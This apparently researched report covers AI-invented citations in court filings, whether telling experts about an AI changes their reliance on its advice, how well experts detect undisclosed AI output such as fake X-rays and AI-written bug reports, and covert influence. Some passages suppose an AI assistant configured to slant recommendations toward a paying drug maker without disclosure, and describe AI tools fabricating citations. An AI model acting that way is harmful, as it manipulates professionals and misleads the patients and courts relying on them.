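Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that these filings have persisted despite judges' orders on AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Charlotin's explanation, quoted in OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), is that "AI is just too good — but not perfect". A lawyer who has checked fifty citations and found them all correct will be tempted not to check the next one.

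Notice of AI use could help in one situation, when a partner signs a brief without knowing that a junior lawyer drafted it with AI. A label on the draft would give her a reason to look up the citations. The database doesn't show how common this is, because 466 of its 587 lawyer entries list the AI tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified".

### What the count can't show

The database contains only failures that a court noticed. It leaves out the invented citations that lawyers caught before filing, so it can't be used to measure how good lawyers are at catching them. Suppose lawyers let 400 drafts with invented citations through in a year. The database would look the same whether their AI tools had produced 20,000 such drafts, in which case the lawyers caught 98% of them, or 1,000, in which case they caught only 60%.

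Total use of AI in court filings is also unknown. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined in Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. But one AI detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. An error rate per AI-assisted filing based on that detector could therefore vary almost tenfold.

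Vaquill found that only 116 of the database's 587 lawyer entries are marked with a professional sanction. Others record a warning or an order to explain.

The recent trend is encouraging but uncertain. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely credits better AI models, and he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. But part of the drop is probably due to delays in adding decisions to the count. The total grew by 150 between Vaquill's download and Robert's article, more than all the fourth-quarter cases, so Charlotin must have been adding older decisions too. The figures for recent quarters will probably rise.

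The count could also fall because the remaining errors are harder to see. Judges and opposing lawyers can discover in seconds that a cited case doesn't exist, but a misdescription of a real case may go unnoticed. As AI models stop inventing cases, the database may record fewer errors even if lawyers haven't become any better at checking.

Scientific references are easy to check in bulk, so researchers have been able to measure the equivalent problem in science. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, whether or not anyone had complained about them. It conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. These were especially common in papers by small teams and early-career researchers, which suggests that experience or extra co-authors help. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of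 them.

Someone could also measure errors in court filings by drawing a random sample and looking up every citation, including those nobody had challenged. This would give separate error rates for lawyers and for people representing themselves. It would catch only invented cases and citations that don't match the case named, because finding other errors requires reading the decisions.

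## Does telling experts about an AI change how they use its advice?

Telling experts that an adviser is an AI changes what some of them think of its advice but doesn't seem to change their decisions much. Explaining the AI's reasoning has mixed results, and some explanations lead experts to accept more wrong answers. The most promising notices include a separate rating for each answer. In a 2026 trial, physicians who saw such ratings and the AI's general accuracy scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only its advice.

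Experts' mistakes with AI are a reason to require more disclosure only if disclosure reduces those mistakes. If a doctor follows wrong AI advice just as often after reading a warning, the warning doesn't protect her patient, and it may help the AI company blame her for the mistake.

### Telling experts that the adviser is an AI

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of an AI label on its own. They gave each of 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, with a short description of each patient and a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

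The 138 radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI, and this effect was about half as large as the effect of the advice being wrong. The other 127 physicians worked in internal or emergency medicine and had less training in reading X-rays. Their ratings didn't differ significantly with the label.

Labeling advice as an AI's rather than a colleague's didn't significantly change the accuracy of diagnoses by radiologists or other physicians. The result for the other physicians was close enough to statistical significance that the label may have had a small effect. Radiologists who thought less of the AI's advice still relied on it as much as on a colleague's. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice.

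Experts' opinions of AI advice also vary between experiments. In *Do as AI say*, radiologists rated advice lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human, but in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated it higher. They were most accurate when the supposed AI also marked the relevant area on the X-ray. All the advice in that experiment was correct, so it can't show whether the label would also make physicians trust wrong advice more.

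*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs. Seeing an AI's suggested doses changed their prescriptions significantly, while seeing what other doctors had prescribed did not. The two sources may have suggested different doses, so the AI label isn't the only possible explanation for the difference. The researchers measured how much the prescriptions changed, not whether they improved.

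An older experiment suggests that some experts lose accuracy by ignoring advice from any source. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people for an estimate, showed them some advice and let them revise. They measured how far people moved towards the advice:

Weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Weight on advice is how far someone moves from her first answer toward the advice she receives. If she guesses that a person in a photograph weighs 183 pounds, sees an estimate of 163 and changes her answer to 173, her weight on advice is 50%. In one experiment, laypeople gave the same advice a weight of 45% when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people.

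Logg and colleagues then compared 301 online participants with 70 US national security professionals, most of whom worked for the government. Everyone estimated a person's weight and made three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the EU by July 2017. The professionals relied little on any advice, whatever its supposed source. As a result, online participants who were told their advice came from an algorithm forecast more accurately than the professionals.

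The professionals also discounted human advice, so the AI label can't explain their behaviour. The experiment is also a poor guide to how professionals behave today, because many now use AI daily. For instance, physicians in a study by Qazi and colleagues often followed errors planted in ChatGPT's advice.

### Telling experts how accurate it is

Suppose a doctor makes the right diagnosis in 70% of difficult cases, and a tool does so in 90%. Knowing both figures would help her decide how much to rely on the tool overall, but she still wouldn't know which of its answers were wrong. If she becomes slightly more suspicious of every answer, she may reject more right answers than wrong ones, because nine times as many answers are right.

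In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a notice that also covered individual answers. The 72 physicians, who all had training in AI, each worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. In three of the cases, the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

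Physicians in the control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. Each rating was averaged from the assessments of three AI models from different families. Reviewers who didn't know the physicians' groups scored their reasoning, and the group that saw the accuracy information scored 7.6 points higher.

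That figure is an average over all six cases. If the notices made no difference when the advice was right, they raised scores on the three cases with flawed advice by about 15 points. In the same group's earlier trial, flawed advice lowered physicians' scores by 14 points, also averaged over six cases. The two averages suggest the notices may undo about half of that loss, though the trials used different versions of ChatGPT and may differ in other ways.

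The researchers didn't test the two notices separately, but the traffic light probably accounted for most of the effect. The benchmark figure didn't show which recommendations were wrong. It may even have made ChatGPT look too reliable, because the researchers had planted errors in half the cases.

The traffic light also goes beyond what people usually mean by disclosure, because it gives the doctor a second opinion from three other AIs, which a provider can't put in a manual. It doesn't help if all three make the same mistake as ChatGPT, because the doctor then sees a green light next to a wrong answer.

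*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) describes a survey in which experts saw some predictions that were wrong despite a low uncertainty score. The scores alone weren't enough to prevent overconfidence. Explaining where the uncertainty came from made experts more confident in right predictions and less confident in wrong ones with high scores. For wrong predictions with low scores, the explanation had mixed effects, and some experts became more confident because it matched their own doubts about the case. The survey measured only confidence, so it can't show whether the experts would have made better diagnoses.

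The evidence that general warnings work is weaker. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments on a classification task, apparently with members of the public. Participants made fewer mistakes when told the AI's error rate in the first experiment and when given a general warning in the second. In the third, participants given the general warning still followed the AI's wrong suggestions, but they were less likely to repeat its errors later when working alone. The paper also cites earlier studies in which information about AI errors didn't necessarily make people less likely to follow them.

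*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) studied people looking for health information. A warning about risks made participants less comfortable using a chatbot instead of a search engine for medical questions, while an explanation of how chatbots work had no significant effect on their trust. The study measured comfort, not the quality of participants' decisions, so the warning may have made them safer or may only have sent them to worse sources.

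### Telling experts why it gave its answer

In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) used a deliberately biased AI to test whether clinicians who can see an AI's reasons spot bad ones. The study included 457 clinicians in 13 US states, according to The Hospitalist, a news publication for hospital doctors. The clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and about half of them saw explanations with the AI's predictions.

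The clinicians were 4.4 points more accurate with an ordinary AI and its explanations than without AI. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 points with the biased AI, and the explanations didn't significantly reduce that drop.

The explanations showed that the biased AI was relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Few clinicians looking for pneumonia seem to have both noticed this and concluded that they should ignore the AI's answer.

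Explanations also add little in some studies where the AI works well. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's predictions and 88.5% when the AI also highlighted the parts of the image that had influenced it. The gain from highlighting could be due to chance. Explanations did help in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), where 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma significantly more accurately with them than with the AI's predictions alone.

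The format of the advice may explain some of these differences. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases. The last column of the table covers cases where both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong.

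| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Radiologists who gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

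Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists judge whether the AI is right. The last column only partly supports this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses much less often than those who saw a list, but about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly because it persuaded radiologists to accept correct diagnoses and came with better ones.

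The advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant when the researchers compared only cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. But this comparison left out the cases where the format mattered most, and a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy still showed an advantage, so part of the gain is probably real.

The result for the list of five diagnoses is more surprising, because doctors learn to consider several possibilities. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can look complete, so a radiologist stops thinking of diagnoses that aren't on it. A provider that shows alternatives could reasonably believe it had disclosed more and still make its users easier to mislead.

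Citations help in a similar way and carry a similar risk. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, dermatology physicians who were wrong at first adopted the AI's right answer in 76.9% of cases when they thought at least one citation supported it, and in 34% when they thought none did. Apparent support was often a good sign. Among questions that three physicians rated, the AI was right 92.9% of the time when at least two found a supporting citation, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But physicians were much worse at resisting a wrong answer when a citation seemed to support it.

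An explanation meant to encourage people to check an AI's advice can also replace that check. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a small eye-tracking study of people planning nurses' shifts. When the AI explained its advice, participants looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan. They welcomed the explanations but accepted the AI's advice about as often as before. The paper concludes that the explanations reassured participants instead of giving them evidence to evaluate.

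The timing of an AI's explanation may matter as much as its content. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians in Xu and colleagues' skin study deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view, especially if it came with a written explanation. But clinicians in Everett and colleagues' study scored slightly higher when they saw the AI's advice first. Seeing the advice first probably helps when the AI is usually right, and does the most harm in the few cases where it is wrong.

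### How notices can backfire

One worry is that an AI label will lead people to reject good advice. The evidence for this is stronger for laypeople, and even there it mostly concerns their opinions of the advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 participants rated medical advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they thought an AI had written it. They rated it just as low when they thought a human and an AI had worked together. The radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' study also rated AI advice lower but kept using it, which suggests that ratings are a poor predictor of what professionals will do.

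A notice on every answer also takes time to act on. Suppose an assistant gives a doctor 100 answers a week, and 10 are wrong. If every answer carries the same warning, she has to check all 100 to find the wrong ones, which takes five hours at three minutes each. If a flag instead appears on only 15 answers, including 7 of the 10 wrong ones, checking the flagged answers takes 45 minutes. But three wrong answers remain among the 85 without a flag, and she may trust those 85 more than she would if the assistant didn't flag any answers.

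The trials were too short to show when professionals stop noticing such signals. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial saw six cases, and the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' trial saw 20. A traffic light that works on the first day could go unnoticed after a month, especially if it is nearly always green.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire in a different way, by leading the adviser to give worse advice. Advisers who have admitted a conflict may feel morally free to exaggerate, and may expect their clients to discount what they hear. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that people don't discount biased advice enough even when they know about the conflict.

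Suppose an adviser earns more if a client overvalues a jar containing $10 in coins. If he doesn't disclose this conflict of interest, he says $12 and the client believes him, so the client's estimate is $2 too high. If he does disclose it, he says $15 and the client subtracts $2, so the estimate is $3 too high. Disclosure leaves the client worse off even though he allowed for the conflict.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) studied both motives further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. Deck and Tracy ran an experiment in which advisers informed clients about jars of coins, and report in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that mandatory disclosure can make conflicts worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

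Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. They consider even disclosed conflicts of interest dangerous in medicine.

These experiments involved human advisers. An AI doesn't need to feel morally free before it gives biased advice, but the people who configure it might. A company that has told doctors about its advertisers could feel more comfortable ranking sponsored drugs higher. Clinicians could guard against this better if the company also had to publish how often its assistant recommends each advertiser's drugs, because that figure would show any increase in the bias.

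### How large the gains are

The clearest gain from notice was 7.6 points, in Qazi and colleagues' trial, which gave both groups the same advice but only one group the ratings. The 95% confidence interval was 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice as large. Step-by-step reasoning improved radiologists' accuracy by 7.2 points (interval 0.3 to 14.2) over advice with little or no explanation. That gain is weaker evidence for disclosure, because the advice with step-by-step reasoning also contained more accurate diagnoses.

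Experience doesn't seem to make such information less useful. Spitzer and colleagues found broadly similar benefits for radiologists with more and less experience. In the melanoma study, dermatologists' experience was not significantly related to how much the explanations helped them. Neither experiment supports a provider leaving out this kind of information because its users are senior specialists.

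A better trial would separate the parts of the notice. Some physicians would see only the AI's general accuracy, some only the ratings of individual answers, some both and some neither. If the trial ran for several months in ordinary practice, it could also show whether physicians keep looking at the ratings and start to miss wrong answers that have a green light.

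## Can experts recognise an AI that has not identified itself?

Experts often can't recognise an AI that hasn't identified itself, even in their own field. Ten of the 17 radiologists in a 2026 study looked through 154 X-rays without noticing that an AI had generated half of them. Knowing what AI output looks like seems to help more than knowing the subject. In a 2025 study, people who often used chatbots for writing identified 93% of AI-written articles, while people who didn't did about as well as guessing.

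The argument that an expert needs no identity notice assumes that she can recognise an AI without one. To test this, researchers mix AI-made items with genuine ones and ask people to sort them. The hit rate is the share of AI-made items that people recognise, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine items they wrongly call AI. Both rates are needed because someone who called everything AI would have a perfect hit rate without being able to tell the two apart. The base rate, the share of all items that are AI-made, also matters because it affects how often a suspicion is right.

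### Radiologists and fake X-rays

In 2025, Mickael Tordjman and colleagues asked 17 radiologists from six countries to rate the quality of 154 X-rays and diagnose each one. The radiologists didn't know that ChatGPT had made 77 of them. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, only seven of the 17 mentioned AI-generated images, according to the abstract of the study, which appeared in *Radiology* in March 2026 and is reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal, reports this as 41%. The figure doesn't measure how many of the fake X-rays each radiologist noticed.

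The researchers then told the radiologists that some X-rays were fake and asked them to sort real from fake. They were right 75% of the time on average, with individual scores from 58% to 92%. Hall (2026), in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*, quotes Tordjman as saying that one in five fakes escaped detection. That implies the radiologists caught about 80% of the fakes and, since half the X-rays were real, mistook about 30% of the real ones for fakes.

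A general warning made the radiologists look for fakes, but it also made them suspect many genuine X-rays. The same could happen at a hospital that told its staff only that "some images may be AI-generated". An origin label on each fake would avoid this problem.

In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used newer image models from OpenAI and Google to make fake chest X-rays. Four radiologists each judged 1,600 X-rays, of which 1,280 were fake. They knew they were looking for fakes but not how many there were. They caught 45% of the fakes and wrongly suspected 7.6% of the real X-rays. The hardest fakes to spot were real, healthy X-rays to which the AI had added a disease. The radiologists caught only 30.2% of those made by OpenAI's model.

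The fall in the hit rate from about 80% to 45% probably overstates how much the fakes improved, because the second group of radiologists was also much more reluctant to call anything fake. One way to allow for this is to average the share of fakes caught and the share of real X-rays accepted as real, so that guessing scores 50%. By that measure, the radiologists scored 75% on ChatGPT's images, 69% on the newer fakes and 61% on the hardest ones. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different radiologists and X-rays, but it suggests that newer models are making detection harder.

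The newer fakes still had visible flaws. Wang and colleagues showed each radiologist the altered X-rays she had missed, each beside a real X-ray of the same disease, and asked her which was fake. The radiologists were right 79% of the time for OpenAI's images and 84% for Google's. In a clinic, though, a doctor rarely has a matching real image for comparison, and she has no reason to look for one.

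### People who write with AI

Neither X-ray study included laypeople. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, compared two kinds of reader on the same articles, although neither group consisted of experts in the usual sense. They hired nine freelancers to read 60 non-fiction articles, half from publications such as the *New York Times* and *Scientific American* and half written by GPT-4o using the same headlines.

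Four of the freelancers didn't use AI models or used them only for tasks other than writing. They caught 56.7% of the AI articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones. The other five, who often used AI for work such as editing and copywriting, caught 92.7% of the AI articles and flagged about 3% of the human ones. Neither group had been trained or told which answers were right.

The readers whose accuracy was close to chance rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5, not far below the 4.39 of the readers who were nearly always right. A professional's confidence that she would spot an AI is therefore weak evidence that she would.

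Nine people is a small sample. Russell and colleagues began with five readers, one of whom did almost perfectly, and then recruited four more with a background similar to that reader's. All four also did well, so the background predicted success in new readers.

The non-users treated any fancy word or a neutral tone as a sign of AI. They also expected humans to write more grammatically than AI, when the opposite is true. The heavy users, by contrast, knew which words and sentence patterns the models overused.

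Judging other people's writing for a living, as journal reviewers, teachers and editors do, may not help someone recognise an AI's. If the results carry over, a teacher who has marked essays for thirty years but never written with a chatbot would probably do no better than the four non-users. Russell and colleagues don't claim that their results apply to scientific papers, and student essays also differ from magazine articles.

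Suppose a teacher marks 100 essays, ten of them written by AI. If she detects AI as well as the non-users did, she will flag about six of the ten, along with about 47 that students wrote. If she detects it as well as the heavy users did, she will flag about nine of the ten and three that students wrote. A quarter of her accusations would still be false. Wang and colleagues raise the same problem for X-rays. Fakes are much rarer in ordinary practice than in their experiment, so a radiologist's suspicion would more often be wrong.

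Russell and colleagues also tested the heavy users on articles by o1-pro, a newer and more advanced OpenAI model, and then on articles that o1-pro had written with instructions to avoid the telltale signs of AI writing. The group's average detection rate fell from 93% to 79% and then to 74%. One reader, who took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, caused the entire drop by catching 17% of the first set and none of the second. The other four still averaged more than 90%, and a majority vote of all five was wrong on only one of the study's 300 articles.

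This suggests that a panel of experienced readers can detect AI text, but most professionals read alone and wouldn't know whether they were the one reader in five fooled by a new model. o1-pro is also two years old now, so the study can't show how well these readers would do against current models.

### Subject knowledge and familiarity with AI

Knowledge of a subject, such as how a healthy lung looks or how a program works, is a different skill from familiarity with what AI systems produce. The table shows which readers had each skill.

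| Readers | Knew the subject | Knew AI output | Share of items made by AI | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 radiologists, X-rays by ChatGPT | Yes | Not measured | 50% | about 80% | about 30% |
| Four radiologists, X-rays by newer models | Yes | Not measured | 80% | 45% | 8% |
| Four freelancers, articles by GPT-4o | No more than any reader | No | 50% | 57% | 52% |
| Five freelancers, the same articles | No more than any reader | Yes | 50% | 93% | 3% |

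Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of familiarity, because both groups read the same articles and neither needed special knowledge to understand them. The first two rows can't be compared with the last two, since spotting a fake X-ray is a different task from spotting a fake article.

Within radiology, more experience doesn't seem to help much. In Tordjman and colleagues' study, radiologists' accuracy wasn't related to their experience, which ranged from 0 to 40 years. In an older test with CT scans, *Realistic High-Resolution Body Computed Tomography Image Synthesis*, ten readers in three experience groups scored between 58% and 61%, with no significant difference between the groups.

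Wang and colleagues' results give slightly more support to the idea that experience helps. Calculated from the number of altered X-rays each radiologist missed, the detection rate was only 12% for the one with four years of experience, compared with 51%, 30% and 43% for those with 13, 16 and 20 years respectively. Four people are too few to show a trend, and the least experienced may have been the most reluctant to call an image fake.

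Subject knowledge does help when the AI gets the subject wrong. Radiologists who specialise in bones and joints were significantly better than others at spotting ChatGPT's fake images, probably because the bones were often too smooth. They would lose this advantage if the AI stopped making that mistake. People familiar with AI output don't depend on such mistakes, since an accurate article can still read like a chatbot's. But models differ, so familiarity with one may not carry over to another. One of the heavy AI users in Russell and colleagues' study, who had never used Anthropic's Claude, wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles as AI-written in the set that included Claude's.

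People can probably learn to recognise AI output. Tordjman and colleagues have published a set of fake X-rays with quizzes for this purpose. A hospital that wanted its doctors to recognise AI output would do better to teach them with examples than to rely on their medical training, and it would have to update the examples with every new model.

### What happened to curl

Open-source software offers a test outside the laboratory. Anyone can read an open-source project's code, report faults and propose changes, and the project's maintainers decide what to do with these contributions. Maintainers are experts on their own code, and much of what they receive comes from strangers who may or may not have used AI.

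Daniel Stenberg created curl, a data-transfer program that runs in phones, cars and game consoles. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a report sent to the project in May 2025. The sender said curl had a new kind of security hole and supplied a demonstration and output from a debugging tool. The report looked credible, but it concerned a function that doesn't exist in curl, and the debugging output was fake. Stenberg said he wasted far too much time on it because he was "a little bit inexperienced back then".

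He knew curl as well as anyone but lacked experience with AI-written reports. His knowledge of curl let him prove the report false, but only after he had spent time on it. Familiarity with such reports would have let him suspect it at a glance.

He has since learned the signs. AI reports, he says, are too polite and far too long, in perfect English, with capital letters throughout the title and three bullet points under every paragraph. When he asks the sender a question, the answer opens with an apology for the misunderstanding. These signs are all in the prose, and *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) describes AI-generated code as virtually impossible to distinguish from human-written code. A contributor who writes her own message and uses AI only for the code may therefore leave no sign of it.

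Curl paid between $500 and $10,000 for each real security hole, and Stenberg thinks the money attracted the bogus reports. The share of reports that were real fell from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. He added a question about AI use to the submission form, but after the first three or four reports, senders stopped admitting to it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Curl ended the payments on 1 February 2026.

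The reports then improved. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post from April, Stenberg writes that bogus reports are no longer a problem and that 15% to 16% of reports identify a real vulnerability, at least as high a share as before AI. Reports arrive about twice as often as in 2025, and Willison (2026) quotes a later post in which Stenberg says that curl gets more than one a day. Almost every report now involves AI. Senders rarely say which tool they used, and Stenberg doesn't mind.

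This weakens one reason for wanting a declaration. In 2025, if Stenberg had known that an AI wrote a report, he could have inferred that it was probably bogus. By April 2026 he could have inferred very little, because nearly all reports came from AI and the reports were about as reliable as those that humans used to send.

Curl's experience can't show how good Stenberg is at recognising AI. He says he can tell by the wording and the level of detail, but nobody has checked whether he is right. When nearly every report involves AI, a maintainer could almost always be right just by assuming that every report does.

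### Rules on declaring AI help

Many software maintainers ask contributors whether they used AI, which they would have little need to do if experts could easily recognise AI contributions. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) covers 281 policies on AI contributions, most of them from the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Of these policies, 48.8% require contributors to declare AI help, 46.6% don't mention declaring it and 4.6% say that contributors needn't declare it. Only 14.9% forbid AI-written code.

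*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), an earlier study of 118 policies, explains that projects want contributors to declare AI use so that maintainers can check AI-generated work more effectively. A declaration can alert a reviewer that the sender may not fully understand the code. This helps even a reviewer who knows the code perfectly, because she can't see how much the sender understands.

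The rules vary a lot:

- Deno, a tool for running programs, requires contributors to declare AI help in the description of the change. It doesn't penalise them for using AI, but it rejects changes if it suspects undeclared use.
- RustPython wants the name of the tool and the extent of the help.
- The Linux kernel has stopped requiring contributors to name the AI model, to avoid giving software companies free advertising.
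- Requests, a popular Python library, accepts AI-assisted work but tells contributors to remove any tag that lists an AI as co-author.
- Zig, a programming language, bans AI-generated contributions altogether.

A contributor who follows one project's rules may break another's without knowing it. Under a rule like Deno's, maintainers reject work on suspicion alone, so the rule also depends on how well they can recognise AI. If they often mistake human work for AI output, they will turn away people who wrote everything themselves.

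Maintainers are stricter about AI use in conversation than in code. Of the policies Hora and colleagues studied, 27.8% forbid AI in comments and discussions, and 13.9% permit it. DuckDB, a database project, warns that it may hide comments it believes an AI wrote. Maintainers can test code no matter who wrote it, but in a conversation they want to know that they are talking to a person.

### Do contributors comply?

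The available data suggest that most contributors don't declare AI help. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 projects for proposed changes that maintainers had labelled "slop", meaning low-quality AI output. They found 1,786, nearly all from the past year, and could still examine 1,779 by hand. Contributors had declared using AI at the start in 13.9% of cases, and only after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%.

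This isn't a true compliance rate, because some of the projects may not have asked for a declaration. The sample also contains only work that maintainers disliked and recognised as AI, so it leaves out people who declared AI help on a good contribution and people who hid it successfully.

In 117 of the study's cases, the only reason maintainers gave for the label was that the contribution looked like AI. Contributors protested in 4.1% of all cases, sometimes by denying any use of AI, but Raskin and colleagues couldn't establish how many of them were telling the truth. A wrong label would hurt the contributor, because maintainers accepted fewer than 1% of the labelled changes and typically closed the others within about six hours.

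Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, counted AI declarations on all proposed changes, not just bad ones, in eight scientific Python projects that ask for them. In the median project, 4.56% of the changes proposed between January and September 2026 carried a declaration. If contributors had used AI for a quarter of those changes, they would have declared it in fewer than one in five of the cases where they used it.

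Among 11 quantum-computing projects, only three of which ask contributors to declare AI use, the median rate of declared AI use was 0.43%. Yet 715 of 917 people surveyed in that community said they used AI for quantum tasks. Not all of them contribute code, but the gap is so wide that a lot of AI help must go undeclared. Asking may raise the rate, though Li and colleagues found more variation among projects within each group than between the two groups.

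Some failures to disclose may not be deliberate. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that many coding agents are "silent", meaning they change code under the developer's own name and leave no mark. A developer who forgets to mention such an agent breaks a disclosure rule without trying to deceive anyone. A provider could prevent this by having its agent add the disclosure itself.

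### When the AI comes from outside

A doctor who opens an AI assistant already knows that it is an AI, so her knowing this doesn't show whether she would recognise an AI that contacted her in another way. When an insurer's voice agent calls her, she is in the same position as the radiologists before they were told about the fakes. She is thinking about the patient's notes and has no reason to wonder whether the caller asking for them is an AI.

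Using the assistant every day may make her somewhat familiar with AI output, as writing with chatbots did for the best readers in Russell and colleagues' study. But what she learns from its written answers may not help her recognise a synthetic voice or a letter written by a different model.

Outsiders who submit AI work can also have a reason to hide that it came from AI, unlike the maker of an AI assistant. The bug hunters wanted money from curl, and Tordjman warns that someone could support a lawsuit with a fake X-ray of a fracture. The EU requires AI agents that contact people to identify themselves, but that duty probably doesn't cover a person who submits an AI's report under her own name. Rules like curl's do cover her, but she can ignore them.

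For images, Tordjman and colleagues therefore recommend invisible watermarks and a cryptographic signature that the technologist's equipment attaches when it takes the X-ray. Wang and colleagues also want hospitals to verify where an image came from instead of relying on the reader to spot a fake. Unlike labelling fake images, signing genuine ones doesn't require the forger's cooperation. An insurer could ask for a signed X-ray. Signatures don't solve the problem for bug reports and letters, because a person can sign a text that an AI wrote.

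## Are experts harder to manipulate than laypeople?

Experts are probably harder to manipulate about facts they know well. Their knowledge protects them less when several answers are reasonable and someone pays to promote one of them. Doctors who accept meals from drug companies prescribe the promoted drugs more often, and most doctors think such marketing sways only their colleagues. Recent experiments on AI persuasion mostly recruited members of the public. In one, telling people that they were talking to an AI did not change its influence, but telling them what it was trying to do halved it.

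Manipulation here means influence that works by hiding its aim or its source. Suppose an AI assistant recommends an outdated blood thinner to a doctor. If its medical literature is old, that is an honest error. If the drug's maker paid for the recommendation and the doctor can't know this, the maker is manipulating her, even if the wording is the same. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) likewise treats covert influence as objectionable because its purpose is concealed.

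Training helps more against errors than against manipulation. Errors can favor any conclusion, and some contradict what a doctor knows. A sponsor wants every answer slanted the same way and has good reason to keep each one defensible. Doctors catch AI errors better than laypeople do, but that record is a poor guide to how well they would resist a paid slant.

### Do free meals change what doctors prescribe?

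*Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) compared federal records of drug companies' payments with the prescriptions of 279,669 American physicians. It covered the most-prescribed brand-name drug in each of four classes. Of the payments promoting these drugs, 95% were meals, worth less than $20 on average.

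Physicians who had received a single meal promoting a drug were more likely to prescribe it over others in its class. The odds were 1.18 times as high for a cholesterol drug, 1.52 and 1.70 times as high for two blood pressure drugs, and 2.18 times as high for an antidepressant. More meals and more expensive meals were associated with higher prescribing rates.

The ratios correspond to small absolute differences. The antidepressant made up 0.6% of prescriptions in its class. If that was the rate for doctors who had no meal, the rate for doctors who had one would be about 1.3%.

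DeJong and colleagues describe the link between meals and prescribing as an association, not cause and effect. Sales representatives may buy lunch for doctors who already like the drug, and those doctors may be more likely to attend. The payment records also covered only August to December 2013, while the prescriptions covered the whole year, so many of the prescriptions must have come before the recorded meals.

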